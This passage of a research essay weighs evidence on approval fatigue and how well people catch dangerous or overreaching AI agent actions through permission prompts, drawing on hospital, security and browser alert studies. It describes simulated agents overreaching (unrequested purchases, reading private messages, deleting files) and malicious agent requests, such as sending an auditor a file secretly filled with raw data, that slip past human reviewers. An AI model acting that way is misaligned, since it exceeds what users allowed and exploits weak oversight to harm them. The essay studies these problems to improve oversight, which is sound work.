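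An experiment that varied the number of warnings gives better evidence that the number matters. According to Vance and colleagues, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues (2014) showed online workers the same dialog box at four frequencies. Showing it more often cut the share of people who immediately noticed a change in its message to about a third. In a similar experiment the year before, only 14% noticed the change immediately after a rapid series of dialogs.

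Vance and colleagues object that laboratory studies like these pack an unrealistic number of warnings into a short session. That criticism is fair for web browsers, but a coding agent in a strict mode can produce dozens of similar prompts in an hour. Short sessions may also be a reasonable guide to longer periods. In *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (2017), Vance, Kirwan and colleagues found the same pattern of habituation across a working week and concluded that single-session studies are valid proxies for longer ones.

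In the app-store experiment, the odds that a student would refuse a risky app were about 2.2 times as high after a break of a day or more, although the statistical evidence was fairly weak. Turan's fatigue curve ignores rest, so it may overestimate how tired a reviewer becomes over several days.

The changing designs kept more of people's attention for three weeks, but that is too short a period to show whether they would still work after a year. The researchers used 16 variations, and a programmer who sees prompts all day would soon recognise them all. A new colour or animation also does not help someone who reads the prompt carefully but cannot tell whether the command is dangerous.

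### A stop that doctors could barely avoid

Another approach is to make a warning harder to dismiss. Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested this in a randomized trial published in 2010. The warning was about prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to suffer bleeding.

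The researchers changed the hospital's ordering software so that it blocked the second drug unless the clinician certified that the patient needed both. Penn Medicine, which includes the university's hospitals and medical school, describes the certification process as deliberately inconvenient and calls the result a "nearly hard stop". The trial randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia medical centres to either this stop or the usual practice, in which a pharmacist intervened.

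Between August 2006 and February 2007, the clinicians' 8,826 prescriptions for either drug set off 342 alerts. The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. Clinicians responded as desired to 111 of 194 alerts (57%) in the group with the stop, and to 20 of 148 (14%) in the usual-practice group.

The university's ethics board ended the trial early because four patients in the group with the stop had received necessary treatment late, two of them the antibiotic and two warfarin. Penn Medicine reports that none of them came to harm, and The People's Pharmacy, a consumer health site, puts the longest delay at three days. The board had at first rejected the trial because it thought the stop would so obviously work that withholding it from half the clinicians would be unethical.

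If clinicians facing the stop had responded like the others, they would have dropped about 26 of their 194 orders. They dropped 111, so the stop led to about 85 more dropped orders and four known delays, or roughly 21 additional dropped orders per delay. Whether that tradeoff is good depends on how many of those 85 orders would have caused bleeding, and how badly. Some would have been correct, since Penn Medicine says about 300 patients a year at the two hospitals still receive both drugs, sometimes for good reason. If a clinician gave up on a drug that the patient needed, the trial would still have counted this as a desired response.

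The four delays also show that a false alarm can do much more harm than wasting a minute. A check on an AI agent could do similar harm if it held up a command meant to stop a data leak or bring a failed service back online. Estimates of F based only on the time taken to answer a prompt leave out such cases, which matter most for outright refusals and for prompts that may go unanswered for hours.

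A trial of this size can show that a stop changes what clinicians order, but it is too small to measure rare disasters. If one alert in 1,000 led to a death, we would expect about 0.3 deaths among 342 alerts, too few to compare the groups. Six months is also too short to show whether clinicians would eventually have learned to certify every order automatically.

### Trials of fewer and better alerts

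Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, reviewed 69 studies of alerts that appear while a clinician is prescribing. Prescribing improved in 8 of the 13 randomized trials and 50 of the 56 non-randomized studies. The randomized trials are more reliable, because most of the other studies compared a hospital before and after it introduced an alert, and any improvement might have happened without the alert. Only three of the randomized trials, including the Strom trial, reported patient outcomes.

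One trial in the review provides direct evidence on whether showing fewer alerts can make people safer. Nine Dutch intensive care units switched, in random order, to software that warned doctors only about drug combinations considered high-risk for intensive care patients. The trial covered 9,887 patients between September 2018 and September 2019. After adjustment for differences between units and patients, the rate at which patients received high-risk combinations fell by 12% (95% confidence interval 5% to 18%).

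This supports the view that removing unimportant warnings leads people to act on more of the important ones. But only five of the nine units had used drug-interaction alerts before the trial, and in the other four the new software introduced them. The overall figure combines both groups, so some of the improvement may have come from adding warnings rather than removing them.

Redesigning an alert can matter as much as reducing the number of alerts. *Applying Clinical Decision Support Design Best Practices* (2021) describes a randomized trial in 28 primary care clinics that compared a software vendor's standard alert with one the researchers had designed with input from its intended users. They planned to run both for six months, but at a scheduled interim analysis, the standard alert had not changed any prescriptions. In the previous section's formula, such an alert has an e of zero and therefore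 a threshold of 100%, because showing it takes time and prevents no harm, however dangerous the situation.

More informative prompts did better in the trial reported in *Stewardship Prompts to Improve Antibiotic Selection for Pneumonia* (Gohil, Septimus, Kleinman and colleagues, 2024). Doctors often start pneumonia patients on broad-spectrum antibiotics because they fear a drug-resistant infection, though most patients do not need these drugs. The trial randomly assigned 59 US hospitals and tested prompts that gave doctors an estimate of each patient's risk of such an infection, along with education and feedback for the doctors.

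Hospitals with the prompts used 28.4% less broad-spectrum treatment, according to the American Pharmacists Association's *Electronic prompts could improve antibiotic selection for pneumonia*. Patients' length of stay and time to any intensive care transfer did not change, so these measures gave no sign that doctors were withholding drugs from patients who needed them. The trial's design cannot separate the effect of the prompts from that of the education and feedback. Still, the prompts gave doctors a fact about the patient to use in the decision, much as a permission prompt might show the researcher in the first section that another team owns `run_tmp_2`.

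## Experiments with people approving AI agents' actions

Two experiments from August 2026 measured how often people stop an AI agent from doing something it shouldn't. In one, paid testers refused about 14% of dangerous commands. In the other, people with no background in software refused about 60% of the actions that went beyond the user's request. Both figures estimate e, the share of dangers that reviewers stop when shown them.

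### One dangerous command in a coding session

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic compared the testers' answers with those of Claude Code's automatic reviewer on the same commands.

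| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 (89%) |
| Reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 (11%) |
| Total | 143 (13.6%) | 910 (86.4%) | 1,053 |

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. This decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but it accounts for only about 4% of the misses. If the testers had kept up their early rate throughout, they would have missed about 874 commands instead of 910.

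Some testers may already have had a habit of clicking through prompts, and fatigue from earlier work would then explain more of their behaviour. But people also defer to agents when they haven't just faced a long run of prompts. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts worked with a coding agent that favoured options researchers had picked at random. The analysts chose the favoured option 86% of the time.

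A fall of 12 percentage points over roughly 50 prompts means that s, the attention lost per prompt, is about 0.0024. This is between the two estimates from the app-store experiment, 0.0015 and 0.0045. The table shows the results of the earlier formulas for a reviewer who stops 17% of dangerous actions and has one more yet to face.

| Cost of a miss | Threshold, perfect reviewer | Reviewer who stops 17% | Same reviewer, with fatigue |
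|---|---|---|---|
| 50 false alarms | 2% | 10.5% | 11.8% |
| 2,400 false alarms | 0.04% | 0.24% | 1.7% |

At moderate stakes, the threshold rises almost entirely because even fresh reviewers are poor at detecting dangerous actions, and fatigue adds little. At high stakes, fatigue multiplies the threshold by about seven. The estimate of s is uncertain, though, because Anthropic does not report how many testers answered 50 prompts or whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a random point. If careless testers clicked faster and reached 50 prompts more often, part of the fall in detection is due to their carelessness rather than fatigue.

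Adding these testers to the reviewer would have helped very little, raising the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6% (943 commands). The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the reviewer let through. At their average rate they would have refused about 16, so the commands that got past the reviewer were probably harder for people too. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous and people like these had to approve everything the reviewer passed, they would answer about 175,000 prompts for each additional danger they stopped. Asking about everything would be a poor use of their time even if a miss were 2,400 times as bad as a false alarm. It might still make sense to ask about a few actions on which the reviewer's judgment is uncertain, but the study did not test this.

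Anthropic had a commercial interest in the outcome, since it was about to make the reviewer Claude Code's default. The comparison also measures only missed dangers and gives no false-alarm rate for either side, so a reviewer that blocked every command would have scored 100%. According to *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic has reported elsewhere that the reviewer wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions and misses 17% of dangerous ones. Each tester faced just one danger, so the 13.6% could mean that everyone is careful about one time in seven or that one person in seven is nearly always careful. The difference would matter to an employer choosing who should approve an agent's actions.

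It is also unclear how well the testers understood the commands. Anthropic calls them professional testers in its text but developers in the caption of its chart.

The testers had nothing of their own at risk, which may have lowered their score. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they answer agents' permission requests, and found that their decisions depended partly on the environment the agent was running in. Someone who knows that a computer is disposable can sensibly approve a deletion they would refuse at work. But low stakes cannot fully explain the score, because participants in other experiments also had nothing to lose and refused far more often.

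### An assistant that did more than anyone asked

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 US adults who did not work in software to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were needed for what the user wanted, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, including buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages and permanently deleting an old work timesheet. Prompts described each action in plain language, along with the data, recipient or amount involved.

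Participants used one of three permission designs. The first group had to approve every action. For the second group, an AI model automatically approved eight necessary actions and referred the other ten to the participants, including all seven cases of overreach. The third group set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

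| Design | People | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Time spent on decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| Model passes some, asks about the rest | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| User's own rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds, including writing the rules |

Unlike the Anthropic study, this one also measured false alarms. People who had to approve everything refused about 6% of the necessary actions.

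When the prompts were cut from 18 to 10, participants blocked slightly less, though the difference could easily be chance in groups this small. Fewer prompts should have reduced fatigue, and the higher share that concerned overreach (70%, up from 39%) should have reduced distrust of false alarms. The result is therefore evidence against a simple fatigue account at low volumes. It is weak evidence about a programmer's hundredth prompt of the day, because the whole session took about 11 minutes. Even the fatigue curve that Turan assumed for a reviewer with a capacity of 25 prompts would not have begun to fall by the 18th.

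Some of the overreach was hardly dangerous. Among people who had to approve every action, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, but only 21% let it announce their travels publicly. Excluding the phone call raises the blocking rate to about 68% in that group and 60% in the group helped by the model. People were worse at blocking actions that sounded useful. This is a problem for anyone relying on approval prompts to catch overreach, because overeager agents tend to propose such actions.

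The group that wrote its own rules did worst, mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left the decision to a later prompt. Of the 35 participants, 16 chose "ask" for all four categories. When prompted, the group approved 133 of 199 cases of overreach (67%), compared with 40% and 46% in the other groups.

This comparison is not quite fair, because people who chose "never" for a category saw no prompts in it, which left the more permissive people to answer them. But that cannot explain the whole gap. Participants still approved by hand 54% of the group's 245 cases of overreach, a total that includes the cases the rules settled. Yan could not establish why. Writing rules may have made people feel they had already set the limits, so that any request that still reached them seemed acceptable.

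Many also approved things they had earlier opposed. Before the simulated day, participants said how they would want an assistant to handle several example actions. People in the rules group later approved 24 of the 56 prompts for actions they had said the assistant should never take. They most clearly missed a chance to use a "never" rule with private information. Both actions in that category were overreach, so "never" would have stopped them without blocking anything useful, but 23 of the 35 people chose "ask". In other categories, "never" rules also blocked necessary actions, 11 in all.

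Yan assigned the first recruits at random but later added people only to the rules group, to enlarge it. Among the original recruits, the rules group had only 16 people and blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved everything (95% confidence interval 10 to 40). The gap was 20 points (8 to 32) in the full sample, so the later recruits did not create it. They also don't affect the comparison between 18 prompts and 10, which involved only the original recruits. The difference between the rules group and the group helped by a model is less certain, because it was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

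### Why one group caught so much more than the other

Nobody has run both set-ups on the same people, so any explanation for the gap between 14% and 60% is interpretation. The number of prompts probably explains little of it, because Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands even early on.

The wording of the prompts is a better candidate. Users can understand "Permanently delete an old work timesheet" without having to decode a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) attributed 31 of 290 reported problems partly to prompts that showed a command instead of its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains.

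Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) directly tested the effect of an approval prompt's content in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. They divided 80 volunteers among four approval screens and gave each person 12 requests from an agent, six of them malicious. Many of the malicious requests looked innocent in isolation. In one scenario, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals, and the agent asks to send the auditor a file called `report.csv`. The recipient is correct, but the agent filled the file with raw invoice data several steps earlier.

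| What the screen showed | Malicious requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

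People got better at telling malicious requests from harmless ones, rather than just becoming more suspicious, with d′ rising from about 1.3 on the first screen to 1.8 on the last. Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Rearranging those facts may have reduced malicious approvals further, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from 20 points fewer to 4 points more.

The fuller screen took people twice as long as the short prompt, so it is not worth showing every time. If missing a dangerous action is 50 times as bad as spending the time to answer the short prompt, the extra 17 seconds are worthwhile only when the action has more than about a 6% chance of being dangerous. If a miss is 2,400 times as bad, that threshold falls to about 0.14%. Both thresholds would be somewhat higher if the calculation included the additional harmless requests that people refused when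 shown the fuller screen.

Wording cannot explain the whole difference, because people refused 45% of malicious requests even with the shortest screen, three times the rate among Anthropic's testers. Much of the remaining difference may come from how often danger appeared. Half the requests that Hossain and colleagues used were malicious, and overreach made up at least 39% of the prompts in the two groups where Yan fixed which actions people saw. Anthropic's testers saw one planted danger in a session that could exceed 50 prompts. People who keep finding problems have a reason to keep looking, and Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk once violations are rare.

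The dangers and the instructions also differed. Anyone can judge whether they wanted a lounge pass, but recognizing a destructive command takes some knowledge. Yan also told participants that their job was to make decisions as the assistant acted, as if supervising a new employee, while the testers had signed up for a coding study and may have regarded the prompts as interruptions. The 14% is therefore probably the better guide for a coding agent that asks often and is seldom dangerous, though low stakes may have made it too low. The higher figures are better evidence of what people can do when a prompt is clear and they expect some requests to be bad.

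### Checks that save time

The experiments so far treat a prompt about a harmless action as a pure loss, although a check can save more time than it takes if it catches an agent's ordinary mistake early, such as putting the wrong item in a shopping cart. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) models when such checks are worthwhile.

They began by watching eight people deal with agents' errors. The participants usually looked at the final result. If something was wrong, they searched the record from the beginning, told the agent how to fix the first bad step, and waited while it redid everything after that. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. Participants did not like the idea of checking every step either, and one would rather have done the task by hand.

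The model turns this routine into an expected time. Suppose the user last checked step i and will next check step j. The expected time to finish the task correctly is:

time to check step j + P(no error) × time to finish from step j + the sum, over each possible first bad step m, of P(first error at m) × (time to find and correct it + time to redo steps m to j + time to finish from step m − 1)

If each step succeeds with probability a, the chance of completing n steps without an error is a^n. At 87.5% per step, only about 34% of eight-step runs would be free of errors. Checking less often saves checking time but leaves more steps to search and redo after an error. An algorithm works backwards from the end of the task, which is always checked, and finds the next checkpoint with the lowest expected time for each possible starting point.

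Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule on 48 people from a university community. The participants supervised a simulated agent as it shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game, once with the model's checkpoints and once with a single check at the end. The checkpoints cut the average time by 13.5%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them. They reduced the time by about 29% when the agent made a mistake early and by 2% when it made one in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the mistake came late. Each check was also 38% quicker, since people had fewer steps to consider.

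For an error-prone agent, the burden of a false alarm (F) can be lower than the time people spend answering prompts would suggest, because some of those prompts catch mistakes that are harmless but slow to repair. This advantage shrinks as agents improve. For a 16-step task, the model schedules a check after nearly every step when the success rate is 70% or lower, but only at the end when it reaches 99%. The experiment compared the schedule only with a single final check, so it does not show how people would have fared with a check at every step.

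The model is a poor guide to dangerous actions because it counts only time and assumes the agent can redo any bad step. It also assumes a person who checks will always notice an error, but participants in the initial study missed an error in 5 of 40 trials. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions could require a check before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. Without that rule, an agent that succeeded on 99% of steps could delete another team's measurements at step 3 and continue to step 16 before anyone checked.

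## Records from hospitals, security teams and browsers

The experiments on approving agents' actions lasted minutes or hours, and the participants had nothing of their own at risk. Hospitals and security teams have worked under heavy alert loads for decades, with patients and networks depending on the response. Their records come closer to what a programmer faces after months with a coding agent, but they are harder to interpret because nobody assigned the alerts at random and few logs show which alerts deserved a response. A worn-out person can therefore look the same in the records as someone with good reason to ignore a warning.

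### Alarms in intensive care

In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco during March 2013. The 461 patients set off 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 a day per occupied bed, about one every eight minutes.

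Four nurse researchers then checked 12,671 audible alarms for abnormal heart rhythms against the recorded traces and found that 88.8% were false. The share ranged from 32% for ventricular fibrillation, which kills within minutes without treatment, to 97% for one type of slow rhythm. Many of the true alarms needed no treatment either. Apart from those of one patient whose implanted device ended each episode, there were 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that can be fatal. In only 12 of these did the rhythm last 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment, and all 12 were life-threatening. Nurses had to pick them out from about 3,500 alarms of the same type.

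Many of the alarms came from settings that did not suit the patient. One patient with a persistent irregular heartbeat had a heart rate of 130 to 135 beats a minute and an alarm limit of 130, and the monitor averaged 211 alarms an hour for six days. A nurse could have raised the limit to 150 and switched the alarm for the irregular rhythm to a silent message. Another patient, whose heart signal was weak in most of the recorded leads, accounted for 45% of the alarms the researchers checked, so the overall false-alarm rate might be quite different in another month.

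Some alarms stop before anyone could act on them. In a Kenyan neonatal unit, 87% of 565,413 alarms from blood-oxygen monitors lasted 30 seconds or less, according to *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*. A 30-second delay before each alarm would prevent most of them, but it would also alert staff later when a baby was in real danger.

In *Association between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time in a Children's Hospital*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) measured how nurses responded to alarms, which Drew and colleagues had not done. They filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours, during which 5,070 alarms sounded. Among the alarms about a patient's condition, 87% in intensive care and 99% on an ordinary ward called for no action. Nurses took longer to respond to a patient's alarm when that patient had set off more alarms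 that called for no action in the previous two hours.

Alarm fatigue would produce this pattern, but there are other explanations. A nurse who has already checked a restless child several times may reasonably finish another task before going back. A patient who sets off many alarms may also create more work, which slows the nurse down. The researchers concluded only that fatigue could explain the pattern, and called for studies that also measure workload.

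Later research has not settled how strongly alarm load and fatigue are linked. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes this lack of evidence and adds that researchers do not agree on how to measure fatigue, though many use questionnaires. A survey of 70 German nurses in early 2024, reported in *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses*, found no significant difference in fatigue between those who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer. If fatigue simply built up with exposure, we would expect the first group to report more of it, but a survey this small could miss a modest difference.

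Studies agree more that alarms are a burden. The review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* found mainly negative effects in 30 of the 48 studies that examined alerts, and positive ones in 14. In some cases staff or researchers disabled the alarms because nurses had previously been unable to cope with them.

### Reminders that multiply and repeat

Alerts in medical record systems are more like permission prompts, because a clinician has to accept or dismiss each one. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) analysed three and a half years of alerts from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. There were about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted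 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

Clinicians who received more reminders per visit accepted a smaller share of them. The acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit (95% confidence interval 18% to 40%). If that held for an individual clinician, two reminders would lead to 1.4 times as many acceptances as one, and three to about 1.5 times as many. The total would then fall, and six reminders would lead to about as many acceptances as one. The clinicians in the study averaged about three reminders per visit, so by this estimate adding more would not have increased the number they accepted.

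However, the estimate compares different clinicians, who also had different patients. Clinicians who received more drug warnings per visit accepted more reminders, which fatigue cannot explain. Ancker and colleagues suspect that an unmeasured difference between patients, such as how many drugs they took, explains this. The same kind of difference could have exaggerated the 30% figure. Ancker and colleagues also cite a systematic review that found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode.

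About a quarter of the reminders and a third of the drug warnings were repeats, shown to the same clinician about the same patient within the year. Acceptance fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of a clinician's reminders that were repeats. Clinicians dismissed a repeated reminder 88% of the time if they had dismissed it the first time, compared with 52% if they had accepted it. Many repeats therefore concerned a decision the clinician had already made. An agent can avoid such repeats by remembering the user's refusals and approvals, but a remembered approval becomes an allow rule, which may later cover a situation the user never considered.

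Ancker and colleagues found no sign that clinicians tired of a particular reminder over time. Of six new reminders that they followed for at least six months, only one showed an early peak followed by a decline. That reminder was about flu vaccination for older patients, many of whom had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by the end of the season. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference either. These results are more consistent with a clinician who has limited attention for each visit and expects repeated alerts to be useless than with Turan's model of fatigue, in which a reviewer wears out a little with each alert. But six reminders is a small sample, and the paper cites another study in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for clinical trials fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

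### Why a high override rate does not prove fatigue

Clinicians override between 49% and 96% of drug alerts, according to the systematic review that Ancker and colleagues cite. A high override rate can occur without fatigue. If 95 of every 100 alerts concern drugs that the patient should have, a perfectly attentive doctor will override 95% of them. To find out whether doctors are missing dangers, researchers have to check the patients' records and judge each decision.

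*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covered 24,849 drug-interaction alerts at primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. Prescribers overrode about 60% of them. The researchers sampled 496 overrides from the 62 prescribers who overrode most often and judged 68% of them appropriate. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* covered 4,120 kidney-related alerts, of which prescribers overrode 78%. The researchers examined 289 of those overrides and judged only 29% appropriate.

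These figures give a rough upper limit for e, the share of dangers that reviewers stop when an alert shows them. Of every 100 interaction alerts, prescribers accepted 40 and wrongly overrode about 19. Even if all 40 accepted alerts were about real dangers, prescribers stopped about 68% of the dangers shown. For the kidney alerts, the same calculation gives a limit below 30%. Both limits assume that the sampled overrides were typical, which is doubtful for the interaction alerts because the sample came from the prescribers who overrode the most.

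Nanji, Seger and colleagues found the same contrast within one hospital in *Medication-related Clinical Decision Support Alert Overrides in Inpatients* (2018). Clinicians overrode about 73% of allergy, interaction and duplicate-drug alerts. Across all the types of alert in the study, about 60% of overrides were appropriate, but the share was 98% for duplicate-drug alerts and only 2% for alerts suggesting a different drug because of the patient's poor kidney function. The hospital could therefore have removed most of the duplicate-drug alerts with little loss, but a developer who looked only at override rates could easily have removed the useful kidney alerts too.

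Heavy exposure might still have contributed to the errors. In the study of kidney alerts, the 40 prescribers who received more than 20 alerts overrode 90.5% of them, while those who received fewer overrode about 70% on average. But overriding alerts could also increase the number a doctor receives, since a doctor who overrides an alert and keeps prescribing the drug may see the same alert at the next renewal.

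Some reviews define frequent overrides as a form of fatigue. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* treats high override rates as the behavioural component of alert fatigue. Under that definition, an attentive doctor who dismisses a stream of useless alerts is fatigued. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* gave reasons other than fatigue for dismissing alerts. One said that a prompt to update a patient's resuscitation status appeared when the clinician had opened the record to do something else. Some reported less fatigue from poor alerts because they had never relied on them.

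### Security teams and rare attacks

A security operations centre is a team that monitors an organisation's computers and networks and sorts intrusion alerts into real attacks and false alarms. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 at seven centres. One analyst estimated that 99% of the team's alarms were false, but said analysts still had to look at them. In the survey, 14 practitioners agreed that their tools often gave false positives, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming.

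The interviewees attributed most of these alarms to "benign triggers", where the tool correctly detects what its rule describes but the activity is legitimate. One customer sold drop-leaf tables, and each sale set off an alarm for a database attack, because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data. The analyst could not turn the rule off, since a real attack might use the same words. Analysts need to know the customer's business to recognise such cases.

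The interviews record what analysts believe about their alarms. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, measured them, using 115.6 million network alerts from the security team at a US supercomputing centre between 2018 and 2022. For the last 20 months they sorted the alerts by cause:

| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
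| Failed attack attempt | 3,948,645 | 27.4% |
| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 48.9% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.7% |

About one alert in 13,000 came from a successful attack. Successful attacks were even rarer than that ratio suggests, because all 1,114 of these alerts came from three incidents, and 1,101 came from a single break-in. In that break-in, the compromised server began scanning outside machines at 3:44 in the morning, and an analyst cut it off at 7:11. A team of nine could not have read every alert, because nearly 14,000 a day remained after software had automatically blocked 45% of them.

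Over the four years, 4 of the 11 known successful attacks triggered no relevant network alert. In all four, the attacker used an existing user's account, three times to steal data or login details or to send phishing emails, and once to mine cryptocurrency. Such logins are hard to tell apart from those of the centre's own researchers, who connect from all over the world. Lowering the alert threshold on the same evidence would have added noise without reliably exposing these attackers.

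Analysts can judge alarms quite well when they have time to examine them. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 full-time analysts half an hour to judge six cases from their own centre's past alarms. The analysts got 60 of the 72 decisions right. Nine of the 12 recognised one real attack and ten recognised the other, so they caught 79% of the dangers, compared with 14% for the testers in Anthropic's study. But only 22 of the 60 correct decisions came with a correct explanation. Some analysts said that a case had simply felt normal, a way of judging that would miss an attack that also felt normal.

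The analysts knew they were in a study, and two of their six cases were real, so they had more reason to be suspicious than on an ordinary shift. They also had about five minutes per case. At that pace, reviewing the 14,000 daily alerts at the supercomputing centre would take more than 140 people working eight-hour shifts. Because attacks are so rare, a shortage of attention limits these teams more than a lack of skill does.

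Ranking alerts is one way to use that attention better. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, tested rankings on eight sets of alerts. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen true alert ranks above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is no better than random order. Sorting by each rule's severity label scored 0.72 on average. Adding information about the surrounding alerts, such as whether an alert was rare or several different rules had fired on the same machine, raised the score to 0.92. The detector flagged the same events in both cases, but the better ranking put more of the attacks near the top, where an analyst with limited time would see them. However, most of the test environments were laboratory networks, and no analysts worked through the ranked lists.

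There is little direct evidence that security analysts make worse decisions as a shift goes on. Tariq, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues reviewed the field in *Alert Fatigue in Security Operations Centres* (2025), focusing on how to divide work between people and automation. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues examined 87 core studies in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) and found that only a small share came from working centres. They cite analysts' own perceptions and practitioners' reports for the decline in decision quality, not measurements of accuracy over a shift. They also describe how analysts cope with the load, for instance by skimming according to severity or by suppressing whole classes of alert. Suppressing alerts this way resembles a programmer's overly broad allow rule.

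### Warnings that people heed

Heavy use does not always lead people to ignore warnings. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) measured how often people clicked past browser warnings to reach a site, using more than 25 million warnings recorded in May and June of that year.

| Warning | Clicked through in Firefox | Clicked through in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious software | 7% | 23% |
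| Phishing (a site posing as another to steal information) | 9% | 18% |
| Faulty security certificate | 33% | 70% |

People heeded at least three-quarters of warnings about malicious software and phishing. These warnings were usually right, and most people rarely saw them. People ignored certificate warnings more often, and those come more often from a badly configured website than from an attack. This is evidence that people don't click through everything, but it is also consistent with false alarms eroding trust in a particular type of warning.

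The gap between the browsers suggests that design matters too. Firefox could permanently remember a user's decision to accept a site's certificate, while Chrome asked again. Akhawe and Felt suggested that this might partly explain Chrome's higher rate, as might differences in the warnings and in each browser's users. The explanation based on repeated warnings would fit Ancker and colleagues' findings on repeated reminders.

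Air traffic control provides a stronger counterexample because false alarms were common there. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, analysed 495 alerts warning US controllers that two aircraft were getting too close. Nearly half were false, ranging from 28% to 58% across control centres. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that these controllers ignored more true alerts or responded more slowly.

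The controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. They were watching the traffic themselves and used the alerts as a backup, so they could tell which alerts to ignore. A false alarm does much less damage when the recipient already knows the situation. Someone who returns to a coding agent after an hour and finds a prompt waiting knows much less about what the agent has been doing.

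### What carries over to agent approvals

Drug alerts and browser warnings are the closest parallels to permission prompts because they appear before the harm. A heart monitor or an intrusion detector reports something that has already begun. If nobody responds, the emergency continues, so fatigue shows up as slow or missing responses. A permission prompt holds the agent back until the user answers, so ignoring it is safe but wastes time, and the danger is approving too quickly. Slower responses to bedside alarms therefore cannot be used directly to estimate how often users wrongly approve actions.

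Heeding a browser warning is also easier than refusing an agent's command. Someone who turns back from a suspicious site can usually find what they wanted elsewhere, but a programmer who refuses a command stops work they asked for and has to get it done another way. The high rates at which people heed browser warnings therefore probably overstate how cautious they would be with agents.

Nurses, security analysts and controllers are trained to handle alarms as part of their job, and may be held accountable for missing one. Analysts told Alahmadi and colleagues that they passed too many alarms on to customers because they feared fines or looking incompetent. Few people who use a coding agent have been trained to review its commands, and someone who approves a command that destroys another team's data may face no consequences. If trained professionals wrongly override most kidney-related alerts,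 there is little reason to expect programmers to do better just because a prompt includes a reminder to be careful.

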